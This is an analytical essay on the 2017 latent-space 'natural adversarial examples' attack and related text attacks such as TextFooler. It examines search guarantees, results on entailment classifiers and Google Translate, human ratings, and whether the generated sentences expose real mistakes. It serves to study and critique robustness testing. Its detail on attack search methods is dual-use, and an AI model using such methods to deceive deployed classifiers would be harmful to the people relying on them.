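The search returns the sentence at 0.143 after 1,200 queries. Round 10 finds an adversary in a region that round 7 had already sampled without finding one. The simple search would have needed 1,500 queries to reach 0.143, but it would have searched the inner region much more thoroughly. If the hybrid search spreads its sample lengths evenly over each range, only about 220 of its samples fall within 0.123 of $z'$, compared with about 1,200 for the simple search. The hybrid search could easily miss an adversary at 0.09.

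Zhao and colleagues report that the hybrid search is about four times as fast as the simple search, with similar results. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues repeat the figure in their 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. A fourfold speedup is plausible for images but not for the closest text adversaries, at least with the same $N$ and $\Delta r$. To return an adversary at a distance of 0.12, the hybrid search needs at least six rounds: one successful round, four empty rounds to shrink the range below 0.01, and one more in the final phase. The simple search needs twelve, so the speedup is at most twofold. At a distance of 1.24, the hybrid search needs at least nine rounds and the simple search needs 124.

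### How far the guarantee goes

Zhao and colleagues write that their search is "always guaranteed to find an adversary", meaning one that "upper bounds the optimal adversary". The claim about the upper bound is correct, because any vector the search returns satisfies the condition in the definition and so can't be closer than the closest vector that satisfies it. The true minimum distance may be much smaller, and the search doesn't estimate the gap.

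The search succeeds only if the generator can produce a sentence that changes the classifier's answer and a random sample hits a vector that decodes to such a sentence. If a classifier answers "neutral" to every hypothesis that the generator can write for a certain premise, the simple search will widen its shells forever. The hybrid search has a fixed upper limit, so it will stop without finding an adversary. It can also fail when an adversary exists within the range, if every sample misses it.

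A search without an upper limit will usually succeed eventually, because a generator trained on varied captions can write sentences on many subjects. But by then it may be far from the original latent vector. If the latent numbers follow a standard normal distribution, as is usual, a typical vector of 100 numbers has a length of about 10. Adding random noise of length 10 gives a vector of length about 14, and the generator will have been trained on almost no vectors that long. There is little reason to expect sentences decoded from such vectors to be natural or related to the original.

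The boundary attack on image classifiers offers a firmer guarantee of finding an adversarial example. As Wiyatno and colleagues describe it, the attack starts from an image that the classifier already puts in a different class and moves it step by step towards the original, rejecting any step after which the label is no longer wrong. It therefore has an adversarial example from the beginning, though it may need hundreds of thousands of updates to find a good one. A latent search could similarly start from a vector that is known to decode to a sentence the classifier labels differently.

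### Why random samples miss so much

One hundred samples are few for a shell with 100 dimensions, even one only 0.01 thick. *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant* (2023) pictures one direction as the north pole of a sphere. In high dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's area lies near the equator, so a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the pole.

Suppose that the nearest adversary lies due north. A theorem in the University of Houston's *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* implies that less than two millionths of the northern half of a 100-dimensional ball is more than halfway up from the equator to the pole. Nearly all the movement in almost every sample is therefore in irrelevant directions. The samples also leave large gaps between them. According to course notes from UMass, random directions in high dimensions are all about equally far apart, even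 when there are exponentially many of them. On a shell of radius $r$, two samples typically lie about $1.4r$ from each other, which is further than either lies from the centre.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that where the boundary between two classes is flat, or nearly so, the distance to it in a random direction is around $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the factor is about 10. They also found that this result matched the behaviour of image classifiers well.

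Trying many directions reduces the overestimate of the distance but doesn't eliminate it. If the boundary is flat and its nearest point is 0.05 from $z'$, a rough calculation suggests that the simple search with 100 samples per shell would typically first succeed at about 0.19, nearly four times too far away. With 5,000 samples, it would first succeed at about 0.14. The distance the search returns therefore depends on the number of samples per shell, $N$, as well as on the classifier.

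The boundary in the latent space for text is unlikely to be flat. The decoder writes whole words, so the classifier's answer stays constant over a patch of vectors and then jumps. The generator's output may also change a lot in some directions and barely at all in others. Sampling will do better than the calculation suggests if many directions lead to an adversary, and worse if adversaries occupy small isolated patches. If 1% of a shell decodes to a sentence that changes the answer, 100 samples will all miss that part 37% of the time. If the share is 0.1%, 100 samples will all miss it 90% of the time, and 5,000 samples less than 1% of the time. By this measure, the text search, with 100 samples, is much weaker than the search on handwritten digits, with 5,000, even though the text search works in more dimensions than the 64 used for digits.

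### Where the distance starts

Both algorithms measure distance from $z'$, the vector that the inverter produced, because the original sentence has no exact position in the latent space. There may be no vector that decodes to it word for word.

A distance of 0 therefore corresponds to the networks' reconstruction of the sentence, but the search succeeds when the classifier's answer to a candidate differs from its answer to the original. So a reconstruction error that changes the answer can pass for an adversarial example at a distance of almost 0. Decoding $z'$ itself and checking that the classifier's answer is unchanged would reveal such cases with one extra query, but neither algorithm does this.

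The distances reported for text are so small that reconstruction error could account for some of the successes. If the latent numbers follow a standard normal distribution, two random vectors lie about 14 apart, and a distance of 0.12 changes each of the 100 numbers by only about 0.012. The generator and decoder may be sensitive enough for such a small change to alter a sentence, but the latent distance alone isn't enough to tell whether that or reconstruction error caused a given success.

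### A different search under the same name

Software packages that offer this attack may use a different search from the paper's. OpenAttack, a toolkit of attacks on text classifiers, includes a version that cites the 2017 paper. For SNLI sentences, this version draws only 10 samples per round, adding a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to each of the 100 latent numbers. It doubles that range after each failed round and stops after six rounds, or about 60 queries, so it offers no guarantees.

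The search also skips the region closest to the original. In 100 dimensions, changing every number by up to 0.05 in either direction nearly always moves the point between 0.25 and 0.33 away. The search therefore starts at about the distance where the original algorithm would often have finished, and by the last round it covers points about 9 away.

The toolkit's default setting, for film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, doesn't search the latent space. It encodes the review, adds noise, decodes the result once and queries the classifier once. If the classifier's answer hasn't changed, the attack fails. A comment in the code just above the decoding step reads "Something maybe wrong here".

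## What did the original experiments produce?

Zhao and colleagues tested the text version of their method on textual entailment and machine translation, using the same trained generator and inverter for both. They also included some sample perturbations, which are sentences decoded from vectors near the vector of an SNLI caption. The samples involve no target classifier, so they illustrate the kinds of sentences available to the search.

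### What lies near a caption

Some samples stay close to the original, like the one in which the dogs are in a grassy field instead of on the beach. Another group includes "A man is playing an electric guitar". In the sentences that follow, the man is playing an acoustic guitar, then an accordion. He is then "playing with an electronic device" and, in the last sentence, "playing with an elephant".

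The elephant sentence is grammatical and describes a scene someone could conceivably photograph, so a reader checking only for fluent English would accept it. It fails as a variation on a caption about a guitarist because it has nothing to do with music. The wording suggests how the decoder produced it. The decoder writes one word at a time, and the word after "an" has to start with a vowel, as it does in all five sentences. Once "playing" had become "playing with", "elephant" fitted the grammar as well as "electronic device" did.

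A much smaller step can also change the correct answer. The premise that a man is playing an electric guitar on stage entails the hypothesis about an electric guitar but contradicts the one about an acoustic guitar.

### Three entailment classifiers

Zhao and colleagues trained three target classifiers of increasing complexity and accuracy. The simplest, the embedding classifier, averages the vectors of the words in a sentence and adds a single layer on top. Averaging discards word order, so this classifier can't distinguish "a dog chases a man" from "a man chases a dog". The LSTM classifier reads the words in order before applying its own single layer. The TreeLSTM, which was among the best classifiers for this task at the time, follows the sentence's grammatical structure, combining words into phrases and phrases into a sentence.

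The search changes only the hypothesis, and only the classifier compares it with the premise. The generator does not receive the premise, so it would produce the same candidates for a given hypothesis whatever the premise was.

Zhao and colleagues printed the results for two pairs. In the first, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog", and the correct answer is contradiction. The second is the pair about the man among the large trees. Its original hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", and the correct answer is neutral.

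| Original hypothesis | Classifier | Generated hypothesis | Change in the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking his dog | Embedding | The man is walking by the dog. | Contradiction to entailment |
| Walking his dog | LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | Contradiction to entailment |
| Walking his dog | TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | Contradiction to neutral |
| Lost in the woods | Embedding | The man is lost at the woods. | Contradiction to neutral |
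| Lost in the woods | LSTM | The man is crying in the woods. | Neutral to contradiction |
| Lost in the woods | TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed. | Neutral to contradiction |

All six sentences changed the classifier's answer. Whether the new answers are wrong is a separate matter.

Zhao and colleagues observed that, in these examples, the sentence had to change more when the classifier was more accurate. The number of word edits partly supports this. The TreeLSTM took twice as many edits as either of the other classifiers, with four rather than two for the dog-walking sentence and two rather than one for the sentence about the woods. But the embedding classifier and the LSTM took the same number of edits for each sentence, although the LSTM is more accurate.

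The table also shows only six sentences, while Zhao and colleagues ran 3,780 searches (1,260 test sentences against each of three classifiers). Researchers usually print examples that make their point well, so the table is a poor guide to the typical result.

### Probing Google Translate

Most practical translation systems are black boxes to their users, so they suited a method that needs no gradients. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Google Translate, translating from English to German, as it stood on 15 October 2017.

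A translation system outputs a sentence rather than a class, so the definition of an adversary needs changing. Zhao and colleagues replaced the changed label with a probing function, a yes-or-no test that the attacker writes to look for some property of the translation. Write $T(s)$ for the German translation of an English sentence $s$, and let $p(s, T(s))$ be 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. With $z'$ and $g$ as before, the search looks for

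$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \|\tilde{z} - z'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p\big(g(\tilde{z}),\, T(g(\tilde{z}))\big) = 1$$

This is the earlier definition with a different condition. The attacker can choose any property that a program can check.

One of their probing functions passes if the German contains the word "stehen" ("stand"). The search starts from an English sentence about people sitting and looks for a nearby sentence whose translation includes the word:

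| Original | Generated | Google's German for the generated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk. | A man and woman stand on the bench. | Ein Mann und eine Frau stehen auf der Bank. |
| Asian women are sitting in a Restraunt. | Asian kids are standing in a Restraunt. | Asiatische Kinder stehen in einem Restaurant. |
| People sitting on the floor. | People standing on the field. | Leute, die auf dem Feld stehen. |

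These translations are correct because the people in the generated English are standing, so the German should contain "stehen". Zhao and colleagues agree that such examples reveal no weakness, but their reason is that the translation system is quite strong. They suggest using the examples for language learning instead, such as helping a German speaker learn English.

The misspelling "Restraunt" appears in both the original and the generated sentence. Google Translate still translated it as "Restaurant". A generator trained on captions also learns their spelling mistakes, so a sentence can be natural in the paper's sense without being correct English.

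Another probing function looks for a real fault. It passes only if the English sentence contains two chosen verbs and the German contains just one of them. For example, it can check whether "essen" is missing from the German when "eating" is in the English. Zhao and colleagues printed four results:

| Original | Generated | Google's German | What the German means |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sitting in a dim restaurant eating. | People sitting in a living room eating. | Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen. | People sitting in a living-room meal |
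| Elderly people walking down a city street. | A man walking down a street playing. | Ein Mann, der eine Straße entlang spielt. | A man playing along a street |
| A man looks back while laughing and walking. | A man is laughing walking down the ground. | Ein Mann lacht auf dem Boden. | A man laughs on the floor |
| She is cooking food while wearing a dress. | She is cooking dressed for a wedding. | Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit. | She cooks for a wedding |

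The translation of the wedding sentence is the clearest error. The English is acceptable, but the German describes a woman catering for a wedding instead of one dressed for it. In the German version of the street example, the man is no longer walking. The laughing man example is weaker evidence, because "laughing walking down the ground" is poor English that a translator could reasonably struggle with.

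In the living-room example, Google Translate kept the verb "essen" but wrongly joined it to the word for living room, producing the compound noun "Wohnzimmeressen". A test that looks for "essen" as a separate word would miss it. Zhao and colleagues gloss the German as "People sitting in a living room", which leaves out the meal.

The dropped-verb test has an advantage over the entailment experiment because the generated sentence doesn't need to keep the original's meaning or label. A translation should convey the meaning of its own source sentence. If the English mentions walking and the German doesn't, the translation has probably lost something, even if the English is very different from the original sentence. A person still has to check the result, since German may express the same idea without a separate verb.

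Zhao and colleagues conclude that Google Translate often drops English words that act as gerunds. Their examples show that it sometimes dropped verb forms, but not how often, because they searched specifically for those cases and don't report how many sentences it handled correctly. One of the four missing words, "dressed", isn't a gerund.

### Digits, churches and towers

The image experiments used the same search with a generator trained on pictures. For handwritten digits from MNIST, the targets were a random forest of five trees and LeNet, an early convolutional network. The generated digits look like different handwriting rather than the original with noise on top. Fading the vertical stroke of a 5 led LeNet to classify it as a 3. Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell churches from towers, using 126,227 small colour photographs of each. Its accuracy was only 71.3%, compared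 with about 50% for guessing. To change its classification from "church" to "tower", the search produced images with sharper roofs, narrower buildings or a tower in place of a tree. In the other direction, it narrowed the Eiffel Tower and turned a woman into a building. Unlike FGSM's noise, such changes are easy to see and describe, but some of them also change what is in the picture.

### What people thought of the results

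Zhao and colleagues ran two small pilot studies to check whether people found the generated adversaries natural and close to the originals. For digits, they chose 20 images, two of each digit, and generated one adversary against the random forest and one against LeNet for each image. They collected 13 responses to each question. For text, they used 20 premise-hypothesis pairs, each with one generated hypothesis against the LSTM and one against the TreeLSTM, and collected four responses to each question.

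| Question | Adversaries against the less accurate classifier | Adversaries against the more accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does the digit look handwritten? | 0.88 (random forest) | 0.71 (LeNet) |
| Which digit is closer to the original? | 0.87 (random forest) | 0.13 (LeNet) |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.86 (LSTM) | 0.78 (TreeLSTM) |
| Is the sentence similar to the original? | 0.81 (LSTM) | 0.58 (TreeLSTM) |

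People thus judged most of the generated sentences grammatical, a respectable result for a text generator in 2017. But the pilot has no baseline, because Zhao and colleagues report no ratings of unaltered SNLI captions. People might not call all of those grammatical either, given spellings such as "Restraunt". A score of 0.86 would be excellent if real captions scored 0.88 and less impressive if they scored 0.99. The digit ratings also lack a baseline, since Zhao and colleagues don't report how often people thought real MNIST digits looked handwritten.

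With four responses to each of 20 sentences, the text scores correspond to 69 and 62 out of 80 answers for grammar, and 65 and 46 for similarity. The grammar gap between the two classifiers is seven answers, which chance could easily produce. The similarity gap is 19 answers, too large to attribute to chance if the answers are independent. They aren't fully independent, because each sentence received four answers, so a few odd sentences could change the total a lot. Still, the digit study found a much larger gap in the same direction, with more answers.

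In both studies, people judged the adversaries against the more accurate classifier to be further from the original. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their claim that better classifiers need larger changes. But it is also a drawback, because the TreeLSTM is the classifier an attacker would most want to fool, and in about four in ten answers people said the sentences that changed its prediction were not similar to the originals.

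Zhao and colleagues also asked people to compare their method's digits with FGSM's, both made to fool LeNet. People found the method's changes more natural 78% of the time. This result applies only to images and to one setting of FGSM, whose results depend heavily on $\epsilon$. A smaller $\epsilon$ would leave less visible noise but fool the network less often. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the FGSM images they printed may not be representative.

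### What the text experiments left out

Zhao and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for text, the share of sentences for which the search finds an adversary. That rate alone wouldn't have meant much, because the search can keep widening until it succeeds. A more useful figure would be the share of sentences for which the search changes the classifier's answer within a fixed distance or number of queries. Readers could then tell whether "A man is winning a race" is a typical result or a lucky one.

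Zhao, Dua and Singh also didn't compare their method with another attack on text. They criticised the erasure technique of Li and colleagues, but didn't run it on the same hypotheses and ask people to rate the output. That comparison would have tested their main argument for using a generator, that it produces better sentences than editing does. They released their code (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2018, *natural adversary*), so other researchers could try the comparison.

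The most serious omission is that nobody checked whether the original label was still correct after the text changed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume small enough changes leave an input in the same class. In their pilot study on text, they asked participants about grammar and similarity, but a sentence can be grammatical and similar to the original and still need a different label, as the electric and acoustic guitars show. The study already included the premises, so one more question about whether the premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the generated hypothesis would have been enough to check the label.

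Other researchers made this check in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which appeared six months after the first version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues. They presented an attack on SNLI and film reviews, then tested whether people still classified the altered texts correctly and judged them similar to the originals.

Checking whether adversarial examples keep their original label can substantially lower an attack's success rate. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to change a sentiment classifier's prediction by replacing words in a text. They succeeded in about half of the cases, but a separate group judged that only 58% of the successful texts kept their original sentiment. Counting only those texts lowers the success rate to about 29%. TextFooler, the best automatic attack in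 the study, preserved the label in up to 93% of cases. These figures come from word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers, so they don't provide an estimate for the 2017 method, which rewrites whole sentences.

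## Are the generated sentences real mistakes by the classifier?

A sentence that changes the classifier's answer exposes a mistake only if the new answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues' search can't check this because it runs on unlabelled data, so it has no correct answers to compare with the classifier's.

### Right answers that change

As before, $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer to the original sentence $x$, and $x^*$ is the generated sentence. Write $y(x)$ for the correct answer. The 2017 definition requires only that $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$. A strict definition of an adversarial example has three conditions:

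$$f(x) = y(x), \qquad y(x^*) = y(x), \qquad f(x^*) \neq y(x^*)$$

Later papers state the first two conditions explicitly. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) considers only attacks on inputs that the model already classifies correctly. The definition in *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) requires the true label to stay the same. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) explains the reason for this second condition. Changing "the movie is great" to "the movie is awful" will flip a sentiment classifier's answer, but the new answer is correct.

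Textual entailment has three classes, so when a classifier is right about the original sentence and gives a different answer for the generated one, there are three possibilities. If the correct answer is unchanged, the classifier has made a mistake. If the correct answer has changed to match the classifier's new answer, there is no mistake. If the correct answer has changed to the third class, the classifier is wrong, but about a different question from the original one.

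That last case can still be worth finding. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) argues, for images, that an attacker who makes a fake stop sign doesn't need to copy a real one closely, as long as people still see a stop sign. By this looser standard, a generated sentence can differ greatly from the original, but a person still has to decide the correct answer for the new sentence.

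### The six published sentences

Zhao and colleagues give correct answers for the two original hypotheses but not for the six generated ones. SNLI's labelling instructions suggest these answers:

| Premise | Generated hypothesis | Classifier's new answer | Correct answer | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man grilling | The man is walking by the dog. | Entailment | Contradiction, or perhaps neutral | Yes |
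| Man grilling | The person is walking a dog. | Entailment | Contradiction | Yes |
| Man grilling | A man is winning a race. | Neutral | Probably contradiction | Probably |
| Man among trees | The man is lost at the woods. | Neutral | Neutral | No |
| Man among trees | The man is crying in the woods. | Contradiction | Neutral | Yes |
| Man among trees | The man is lost in a bed. | Contradiction | Contradiction | No |

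"The person is walking a dog" is the best of the six examples. It means almost the same as the original hypothesis, and a premise about a man at a grill can't entail anything about a dog. The classifier is wrong about "Walking by the dog" for the same reason, whether the correct answer is contradiction or neutral.

"The man is crying in the woods" is also a real mistake by the classifier. Changing "lost" to "crying" changes the sentence's meaning, but the correct label is still neutral, because a man walking among trees may or may not be crying.

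The sentence about winning a race is harder to judge. If it is about the man at the grill, he is not winning a race, and the TreeLSTM was wrong to answer neutral. But neutral is defensible if "a man" is somebody else in the photograph. The TreeLSTM was clearly right to switch to contradiction for "The man is lost in a bed", because somebody walking among large trees is not in bed.

"The man is lost at the woods" is the case in which the search turned a wrong answer, contradiction, into the right one. The entry may be a misprint. Zhao and colleagues say that all the classifiers predicted the original label correctly in the grilling examples. If that was also true here, the two labels in the entry are probably swapped, and the classifier's answer for the generated sentence would be a real mistake.

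Whether or not this case is a misprint, there may be many like it. The embedding classifier's test accuracy was only 62%. If the 1,260 sentences in the main experiment were typical of the test set, and Zhao and colleagues didn't remove the ones it misclassified, about 480 of its searches began from a wrong answer. For the TreeLSTM, with 89% accuracy, the number would be about 140. A search that begins from a wrong answer can only end at the right answer or the other wrong one.

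So three of the six sentences are clear mistakes, all by the two weaker classifiers, and a fourth is probably a mistake. Of the two sentences for the TreeLSTM, the strongest classifier, one is a debatable mistake and the other is a correct answer. Six sentences are too few to settle the matter, but a good classifier should do well here, since it will often change its answer when the correct answer changes.

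### Sentences that have little to do with the original

Wang and colleagues raise a different complaint, that attacks that search a vector space often produce text unrelated to the input. They give two examples from the 2017 method on SNLI. In one, "two friends waiting for a family together" becomes "the two workers are married". In the other, "a girl is playing at a looking man" becomes "a white preforming is lying on a beach".

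These are bad outputs. The second is ungrammatical, and neither shares much more than a word or two with its original. But Wang and colleagues give no count to support "often", and they left the 2017 method out of their measurements of fluency and diversity. The girl "playing at a looking man" is also a strange thing for a crowdworker to have written. It may be the networks' garbled reconstruction of a caption rather than the caption itself, in which case some of the errors were introduced before the search began.

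We also can't tell from the examples whether the classifier was wrong, because Wang and colleagues print no premises or answers. Suppose the premise were "Two friends wait for their relatives at a station". "The two workers are married" would be neutral, and a classifier that answered "contradiction" would be mistaken, no matter how little the sentence resembles the original. But an unrelated sentence can't simply keep the original's label, so someone has to label it from scratch. It is also less useful for diagnosis, because a developer can't point to the small change that caused the failure.

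A possible cause, suggested by Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *AdvExpander*, is that Zhao and colleagues trained the inverter only on the dataset they were attacking, which may be too little text for a smooth latent space. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that sentences with similar wording rarely had neighbouring codes in ARAE.

Some of the same criticism applies to Wang and colleagues. Their attack rewrites a product review to suit another kind of product, and they assume that this doesn't change the sentiment. In one of the successful examples they print, a negative review of a book that was "lacking in good directions" becomes a review of a kitchen product that is "covered in good directions". The classifier changed its prediction to positive, which the rewrite partly justifies because it no longer complains about a lack of good directions.

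Nobody appears to have counted how often the 2017 method preserves the correct answer. The nearest figures come from Xu and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder to rewrite Yelp reviews so that a sentiment classifier would change its answer. Two annotators read a small sample of rewritten reviews from several versions of the autoencoder. In a version that did nothing to preserve the label, only 12% of the rewritten reviews kept their original sentiment, 8% had the opposite sentiment, and the annotators couldn't tell for the remaining 80%.

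Xu and colleagues then added safeguards one at a time. They first trained the generator to produce sentences for which the classifier only slightly favors the wrong class, with 60% confidence for example, instead of near certainty. This raised the share of sentences that kept their original sentiment to 46%. Using word vectors that separate opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" raised it to 64%, and copying most of the words directly from the original raised it to 68%.

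The 12% is not an estimate for the 2017 method, because Zhao and colleagues trained their generator without the classifier. Xu and colleagues trained theirs against it, which pushed the generator towards words that carry sentiment. The figures do show how badly a sentence generator can do when nothing in its design preserves the label, and that the usual failure is a muddled sentence rather than one with the opposite sentiment.

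### The authors' reply

Zhao and colleagues assume that small enough changes leave an input in the same class. They defend this by pointing out that FGSM depends on the same assumption. When $\epsilon$ is large, the altered image may belong to another class, and they give one of their FGSM images, an altered 8, as an example.

The comparison is partly fair, because no attack can guarantee that the input keeps its label if the size of the change is unlimited. But someone who uses FGSM chooses $\epsilon$ in advance and can look at a few images to check that people still read them correctly. If no change of that size fools the network, the attack fails, whereas iterative stochastic search has no limit on the size of the change.

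If a classifier were perfect, every adversary the latent search found would be a false alarm. FGSM with a small $\epsilon$ would correctly find no adversaries. The latent search, however, would continue until the generator produced a sentence with a different correct answer. The classifier would correctly change its answer, and the search would return that sentence as an adversary. Real classifiers aren't perfect, but the closer one comes, the larger the share of false alarms is likely to be. "The man is lost in a bed" looks like a false alarm.

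A cap on the radius, like the one in the hybrid search, would help with sentences that drift that far. Even with a cap, the correct answer would be more likely to change in text than in images, because a one-word change, such as replacing an electric guitar with an acoustic one, can change it.

Zhao and colleagues also reply that when generated inputs did look like another class, the classifier had needed a much larger change, and that this is why the method can be used to evaluate classifiers. This defends the distance as a measurement, which is a separate claim from whether the generated sentences are mistakes. In making this reply, they accept that some of the sentences aren't.

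### Replacing words can change the correct answer too

Attacks that replace words with synonyms keep most of the sentence, so they can't turn a dog walk into a race, but one bad synonym can still change the correct answer. Wang and colleagues give an SNLI example from TextFooler in which "The two men are friends" becomes "The three men are dudes". If the premise describes two men, the new hypothesis contradicts it, whatever the correct answer was before.

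To measure how much this matters, Shao and colleagues took 200 pairs of questions from the website Quora that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. BERT's task was to decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. Three crowdworkers labelled each pair without being told the answer, and the researchers used the majority label. The researchers also had crowdworkers label the unaltered pairs and pairs altered by their own attack, AdvExpander, which inserts phrases instead of replacing words. They then repeated the test on film reviews from IMDb.

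| Examples | People's accuracy on question pairs | People's accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Altered by TextFooler | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Altered by AdvExpander | 80.0% | 84.5% |

People agreed with the official label on 71.5% of the question pairs altered by TextFooler and 85% of the unaltered ones. The drop of 13.5 points is a fairer estimate of the share TextFooler spoiled than the full 28.5% on which people disagreed with the label. Shao and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

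The drop for film reviews was only 4 points. A reviewer expresses the same opinion many times in a few hundred words, so one odd word rarely matters, but a single word can decide whether two short questions match. Textual entailment also involves comparing two short texts, so the question pairs are probably the better guide to results on SNLI.

A test on SNLI itself gave a more favourable result. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, built an attack that, like the 2017 method, uses only the classifier's chosen label. It replaces words with synonyms until the classifier is fooled, then searches for a version closer to the original that still fools it. They asked people to classify a random quarter of their adversarial examples without seeing the correct labels. People gave the original label to 92% of the SNLI examples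 and 96% of the film reviews.

That is a good score for SNLI, where people disagree even about unaltered pairs. It is high partly because Maheshwary and colleagues discarded any example in which the attack had replaced more than a quarter of the words. They don't report how people did on the unaltered texts, so the remaining 8% may include ordinary disagreement as well as damage from the attack. But the attack does sometimes change the correct answer. In one of their printed entailment examples, the premise says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changes "ski resorts" in the hypothesis to "skating resorts". BERT correctly changed its answer from entailment to neutral, because a ski resort 90 minutes away doesn't imply a skating resort at the same distance.

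Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the text's meaning, instead of asking about labels. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 as the pass mark. Many studies, including the 2017 pilot study, ask whether the altered text is "similar" to the original. Morris and colleagues object to this question because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if the meanings differ.

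TextFooler averaged 3.28. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* had people check the labels for its genetic attack, which averaged 2.70. In one failure, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would agree with the new label.

These ratings don't directly measure how many labels are wrong. The sentence about the man crying in the woods would score badly on meaning, but its label is still correct. When an attack preserves meaning, though, it nearly always preserves the label, so Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the changed text kept its meaning. The adjusted attack accepted only much closer synonyms and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. On single sentences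 from film reviews, its average rating for meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and its success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

Under the tighter rules, the success rate on SNLI fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, though Morris and colleagues didn't collect ratings of meaning there. The rules must also block some harmless replacements, and others that change the meaning but not the label. The rate at which TextFooler finds real mistakes on SNLI is therefore probably well above 7.2%, but very unlikely to be as high as 94.5%.

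## Does the distance searched measure how good a classifier is?

Zhao and colleagues also propose averaging the latent distance $\Delta z$ over many inputs to compare black-box classifiers without labelled data. A more accurate classifier should have a larger average, because it should take a larger change to alter its answer. This comparison doesn't require the classifier to be wrong about the generated sentences.

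### The reported distances

Zhao and colleagues ran the hybrid search on 1,260 SNLI sentences and 100 handwritten digits, ten of each digit. For each input, they recorded which classifier's adversarial example was furthest from the input.

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Average latent distance | Share of inputs with the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Embedding | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
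| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |
| Digits | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| Digits | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |

On both tasks, ranking the classifiers by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report p < 0.0005 on a sign test, which counts how often one classifier has the larger distance but ignores the size of the difference. The TreeLSTM's lead is too big to be luck. The other two text classifiers are harder to separate, because their average distances differ by only 0.02, or two steps of the search, although their accuracies differ by more than seven points.

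The sign test treats the inputs, not the classifiers, as the sample. It gives good reason to expect the TreeLSTM to have the largest distance on most other SNLI sentences, but little reason to expect a fourth classifier's distance to match its accuracy rank. Even if distance were unrelated to accuracy, ranking three classifiers by distance would match their ranking by accuracy one time in six.

Zhao and colleagues tested the link between distance and accuracy much more extensively on digits. They trained networks with one hidden layer of between 2 and 1,024 neurons, and the average distance followed a similar trend to the accuracy. They saw the same when they varied dropout, the share of neurons switched off at random during training. They also trained 80 classifiers with different layer sizes, regularization and amounts of training data, and plotted accuracy against average distance. They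 call the correlation strong but give no coefficient.

The 80 classifiers are the best evidence for the claim, but they all classify digits, and the distances all come from the same kind of latent search. The comparison may also be an easy one, because a network with two hidden neurons is easier to tell from one with a thousand than real systems are from each other, since those often have nearly equal accuracy.

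### Why accuracy and distance should go together

Consider a classifier that is always right. Its answer $f(x)$ equals the correct answer $y(x)$ for every input, so its latent distance is

$$\Delta z_{\text{perfect}}(x) = \min_{\tilde{z}} \|\tilde{z} - z'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad y(g(\tilde{z})) \neq y(x)$$

For a perfect classifier, the distance searched is the distance to the true class boundary, the nearest place where the correct answer changes. An imperfect classifier may change its answer sooner. If the correct answer first changes at a distance of 0.30 but the classifier first makes a mistake at 0.10, its distance is 0.10. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, so the nearest one will usually be further away.

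Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, worked out this relationship for an artificial task. A classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one around it. They proved that if it gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about

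$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The limit holds however the mistakes are arranged. In 500 dimensions, it is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, and all of them came close to the limit, so on this task one could nearly work out the error rate from the distance. But the distance only about doubles when the error rate falls ten-thousandfold.

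On the inner sphere, the correct label never changes, so every change in the classifier's prediction is a mistake. In the latent search, a changed prediction may be correct, because the generator can produce sentences of every class.

### Better classifiers give worse adversarial examples

For the classifier with a mistake at 0.10 and a true boundary at 0.30, the search returns the sentence at 0.10, which exposes a real fault. If a developer fixes this mistake and every other one closer than 0.30, the distance rises to 0.30, as it should. But the sentence the search then returns has a different correct answer from the original sentence, and the classifier correctly changes its answer.

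The same improvement that lengthens the distance therefore turns the adversary into a false alarm.

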